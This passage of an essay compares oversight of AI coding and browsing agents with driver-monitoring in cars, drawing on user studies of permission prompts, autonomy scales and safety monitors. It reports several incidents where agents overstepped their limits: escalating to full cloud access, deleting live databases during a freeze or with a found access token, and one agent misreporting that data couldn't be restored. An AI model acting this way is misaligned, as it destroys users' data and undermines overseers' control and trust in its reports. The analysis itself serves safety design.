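OpenAI has been more direct about the user's duties. *Introducing Operator*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier browser agent, says the agent requires close supervision on particularly sensitive sites. The help page for ChatGPT agent warns that the safeguards "don't eliminate all risks" and describes a watch mode that requires supervision on certain sites. OpenAI's system card also forbids users to bypass the safeguards, which would cover defeating a check on the user's attention, as a driver does by putting a banknote over the cabin camera.

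The contradiction is milder than it was for Autopilot. A Tesla driver had to watch the road every second though the name suggested otherwise, while Anthropic tells users that another check is running while they are away. However, users have to know in advance which work is high-stakes, and an agent can turn a routine job into a dangerous one. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing information, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A user sorting tasks by risk beforehand would probably have judged this one safe to leave unsupervised.

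## Which lessons from driving carry over to software agents?

Programmers and researchers have compared software agents with cars, mostly to borrow numbered levels. The history of attention reminders offers more practical lessons, though some apply only partly to agents because an agent, unlike a car on a highway, can wait for its supervisor.

### Levels for agents

*Vibe Coding and Autonomous Driving* (2025), a programmer's blog post, puts the coding assistant GitHub Copilot at Level 3 and calls this a "hands on wheel" experience, like Tesla Autopilot. But on SAE's scale Autopilot is Level 2, and at Level 3 the driver may stop watching. The post urges developers to stay ready to take over, so a reader using SAE's scale would take "Level 3" to mean the opposite of what the author meant.

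Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, avoid this confusion by naming each level after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
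| 4 | Approver | Signs off on consequential actions and clears obstacles |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log, with only an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues' scale resembles SAE's in one useful way, although it isn't based on cars. The level stays the same when users neglect their role, so a programmer who approves everything without reading it is still a Level 4 approver. Feng and colleagues leave open how to stop approval from becoming "meaningless rubber stamping". They propose that independent bodies test agents and certify the highest level at which each may operate. Giving an agent a new tool could invalidate its certificate, so the developer would have to renew it, much as Tesla has to check updates with the Dutch regulator.

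*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five levels, calls for stricter controls at the higher ones, and cites SAE's levels as proof that such a scale can be a basis for regulation. SAE's levels gave regulators a shared vocabulary, but they didn't specify how well a car must check its driver. Autopilot, Super Cruise and BlueCruise are all Level 2 and check in different ways. A low level doesn't guarantee safety either, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) warns that people may over-rely on agents even at the first level of autonomy.

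*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) has the closest mapping. It separates SAE's Levels 3 and 4 by who is responsible when the system can't continue. A Level 4 car must reach a safe state with no human available. In *Relational Archetypes*, Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet (2026) consider other people on the road as well as the user, using a framework they call preliminary and leave to future research to test. A coding agent can assist a senior engineer while competing with the junior developers who used to do that work.

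Writers who resist the comparison mostly dispute only part of it. *AI Code Is Self-Driving?* (2026), another blog post, points out that nobody would happily ride in a self-driving car with their eyes closed, whereas a coding mistake feels like "no big deal". It argues that this feeling is the danger. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) accepts the history of complacency but argues that involving people more everywhere would only make them complacent faster. It recommends reserving human decisions for the places where people can make them competently.

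### Match the checks to the power

NHTSA faulted Autopilot for combining weak checks on the driver with strong control of the car. The same problem arises when an agent has the password to a company's live database and its supervisor only skims its approval prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends matching human oversight to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, since people can't approve every step of a long task.

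Feng and colleagues distinguish what an agent can do from how long it works without its user. An agent that can only use a calculator may run unsupervised all day, while one with many powerful tools can stop often to ask. If an agent has too little supervision for what it can do, a company can therefore take away some of its tools or make it stop more often. Taking away tools is usually more dependable, because it works even when nobody is paying attention.

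Knowing when to loosen the checks is harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* would relax approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability, but an agent may have earned its good record while people were correcting it. Musk's plan to let drivers text had the same flaw, because it relied on a safety record from supervised driving.

The record also has to be long. If an agent completes 1,000 independent tasks without a harmful action, its true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 unsupervised tasks a month could lead to 30 harmful actions. If the company keeps a supervisor, the supervisor may catch a smaller share of the agent's failures as they become rarer.

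### What a click can't show

A click on a permission prompt is no better evidence of attention than a nudge on a Tesla's steering wheel. A laptop's camera could in principle track programmers' eyes, as some cars track drivers' eyes.

*Looks Fine to Me* gives reason to doubt that this would help much. In its main experiment, 36 people who knew some Python wore eye-tracking glasses while a coding agent wrote functions for them. Some functions had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects.

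Participants' eye movements didn't reliably show whether they would fix a defect. Across the whole group, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute in the tasks where they fixed the defect. But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, their eyes settled on more points per minute in the task where they fixed it.

Time was a better clue, as people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed it, 62.2% against 42.5%. Someone reading code carefully can appear inactive, so OpenAI's watch mode, which paused the agent when the user became inactive, could interrupt them.

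Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether a task had failed. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 failed tasks for which they gave a rating.

Companies may get better results by making the prompts more informative. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke a rule the user had set. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoices.

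Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original rule and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

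Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from summarising those facts could be due to chance. Even with the clearest prompt, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as they did with the shortest prompt. Half of the requests were unsafe, probably a far higher share than in ordinary work, so real users may well do worse.

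When people supervise software agents, it makes more sense to test whether they understand a prompt than to track whether they look at it. A gaze camera can detect a driver looking at his lap, which is a clear sign of danger, but nobody has found an equally clear sign for someone reviewing an agent's work.

### Penalties for careless approval

Autopilot locks out drivers who keep ignoring its reminders. Ignoring a software agent's permission prompt already has a consequence, because the agent stops and waits. Users who answer every prompt without reading it are a harder problem, because a company would have to detect this behaviour before penalising it. It could perhaps plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous request and suspend automatic approval for anyone who approved it.

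Such a rule might suspend most users. In Anthropic's experiment, 86.4% of the paid testers approved the planted command. If users missed planted commands at that rate, independently each time, about 64% would approve three in a row. Tesla's lockouts mainly affected one driver in fourteen. Users who resented the penalty could switch to a rival's agent or turn the prompts off, so a software company would be reluctant to impose one. An employer could impose one more easily, because it decides which tools its staff use.

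The extra care people take after seeing a failure may also fade quickly. Some tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* contained an obvious failure that the automatic checks reported. When the next task contained a silent defect, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When they did one faultless task in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The samples are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but a clear gap remained after a rough adjustment for difficulty.

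Feedback might work better than punishment. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice could explain some or all of the increase. But showing users a dangerous request they had just approved would be easy to try and wouldn't lock anyone out.

### Keep agents where they work

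General Motors allows Super Cruise only on roads it has mapped, however attentive the driver is. Engineers call the roads, speeds and conditions for which they designed a system its operational design domain. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes defining such a domain for AI systems in general, including their field of use and their users. In *Defining AI-Native Systems*, people draw the boundary of the domain, and the agent has full authority inside it and none outside. A sandbox is a simple example of such a boundary.

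An agent's boundaries have to hold even if it disregards its instructions. Tesla advised drivers on where to use Autosteer, but the car didn't enforce that advice. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the software company Replit during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. The agent still deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its recovery tools and working on a mode in which the agent could only plan.

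Drawing the boundary is harder for agents than for cars. General Motors can survey a highway, but nobody can list every task people will give a general-purpose agent. A list of permitted actions would also have allowed the message to the auditor, because sending files and writing to the auditor were both permitted.

Hossain and colleagues tried to solve this with a monitor that traces each file back to its sources. It blocks an action if it finds a violation or lacks the evidence to decide. With one agent, blocking cut the share of unsafe effects that occurred from 43.3% to 5.0%, while slightly reducing the amount of legitimate work completed. They tested it on scenarios they had written themselves, and they don't claim it would work with unfamiliar tools or ambiguous rules. Still, it reduced harm far more than any of their prompts did, and it didn't depend on anyone's attention.

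### Records the maker doesn't control

After the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, investigators needed Ford to decrypt the cars' data. Companies that use agents are often in a better position, because the agent's commands pass through their own computers and the companies can log them. The log should record the commands themselves rather than the agent's description of them, which can be wrong. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore his data by rolling back the database, but he recovered it.

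Outsiders have less information. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists a case from April 2026, in which an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The entry relies on three press reports rather than on the agent's maker, but the reporters had to rely largely on the companies involved. Accounts differ even on whether the data survived. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reported that PocketOS could not fully recover data from the past few months, while the company's host, Railway, says in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that it recovered everything. The two accounts may describe different days.

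A collection of news stories can't give a rate of harm, just as 43 videos can't show how many drivers fall asleep. Required reporting could do better. Companies could fairly refuse to publish agents' logs, which often contain customers' data, private code and passwords. They would find it harder to object to a confidential report of what the agent damaged, what access it had and whether anyone had approved the action, along with a count of all the agent's sessions.

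### Where the comparison breaks down

A driver at 74.7 mph has to react within seconds, but a permission prompt can wait until the user is ready to answer. This is the biggest advantage agents have over cars, and it disappears once the user lets the agent act without asking. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a case in which Claude Code allegedly deleted about 466 files a second. Someone watching the screen could at best have saved some of them.

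Damage done by a software agent may be reversible, though, unlike the harm when a car hits someone. Salerno and colleagues suggest showing in each prompt whether the user could undo the action. Users could then save their limited patience for the few permanent actions.

A driver also supervises only one car, whereas Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each agent asked for approval once an hour and a person took 33 seconds to decide, about the median with the clearest prompt in the volunteer study, the company would need about 275 people doing nothing but reviewing requests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that companies will remove approval steps that slow down fast agents. Software can do most of the checking instead. It can also confine an agent or let it rehearse on a copy of the data, whereas a car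 has no copy of the highway to rehearse on.

Most road hazards are visible to any licensed driver, but the errors in an agent's work may not be visible to its user. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. A reminder to look more carefully would do little to help a user who can't recognise the mistake.

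Regulators also have less power over software agents than over cars. NHTSA could press Tesla into recalling two million cars, but no American agency appears to have a similar power over software agents. The EU's AI Act allows AI systems to be withdrawn or recalled, but those powers are new and largely untested. For now, most limits on agents come from their makers, employers and the companies whose services the agents use.

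### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The PocketOS agent was running in the code editor Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a problem with its login credentials. It found a Railway access token on the user's computer and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the founder, Jer Crane, as saying the deletion took nine seconds and had no confirmation step.

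An ordinary permission prompt might have helped a little. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so it couldn't have shown Crane's staff that the database was live. An alert reader might still have wondered why fixing a login problem required deleting anything. A prompt that read "This deletes the live customer database" would have been much better. But software that can detect that the database is live can also block the deletion, without relying on anyone to read a prompt.

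Written rules didn't prevent the deletion. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, and the agent quoted those instructions afterwards when it listed what it had done wrong.

Restricting the token would have worked better. According to Abdelwahab, it gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment. If the token had covered only the staging environment, the deletion would have failed whatever the agent did. Railway admits that its design made the broad token the easiest one to create.

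A delay before deletion would have helped too. Someone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a delete command sent directly by software took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

Suppose agents attempt 100 mistaken deletions like this one. If people approved them as often as the volunteers approved unsafe requests, they would approve 55 with the shortest prompt and about 24 with the clearest. If restricted tokens blocked 95, only 5 would get through, even with no prompt. If someone then noticed and undid nine out of ten of those, less than one deletion would be permanent. The figures for tokens and undoing are invented, and multiplying them works only if the safeguards fail independently.

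At PocketOS, the same command that deleted the database also deleted the backups stored with it, or at least made them look unavailable. Railway kept separate disaster backups off site. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, Antipov (2026) reports a similar case from July 2026, in which an agent mistook a live database for a test one and the backups restored only part of the data. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it and someone has checked that it is complete.

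### The same database, cleaned up on purpose

Now suppose a car-rental company asks an agent to delete inactive customers from its live database. The agent counts everyone without a booking in the past 90 days as inactive, although many families rent a car only once a year. A restricted token can't prevent this mistake, because the agent needs permission to delete customer records.

A 48-hour delay helps only if someone notices within two days. The company might not find out until the summer, when returning customers can't log in. By then it may have overwritten its last good backup. Even if it hasn't, restoring the whole database from that backup would erase the bookings made since.

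In this case a prompt is the best safeguard because it draws on the owner's knowledge of her business, which a sandbox or a backup does not. Before deleting anything, the agent could ask her to approve removing 41,000 of her 52,000 customers, none of whom has booked in the past 90 days. She can see that this is wrong without reading code, because she knows how often people rent cars.

She still has to read the prompt. If the agent has already asked her to approve 60 harmless searches of the database that morning, she may well approve this request without reading it. The company can avoid that by giving the agent read-only access to search without prompts and requiring her approval only for the deletion.
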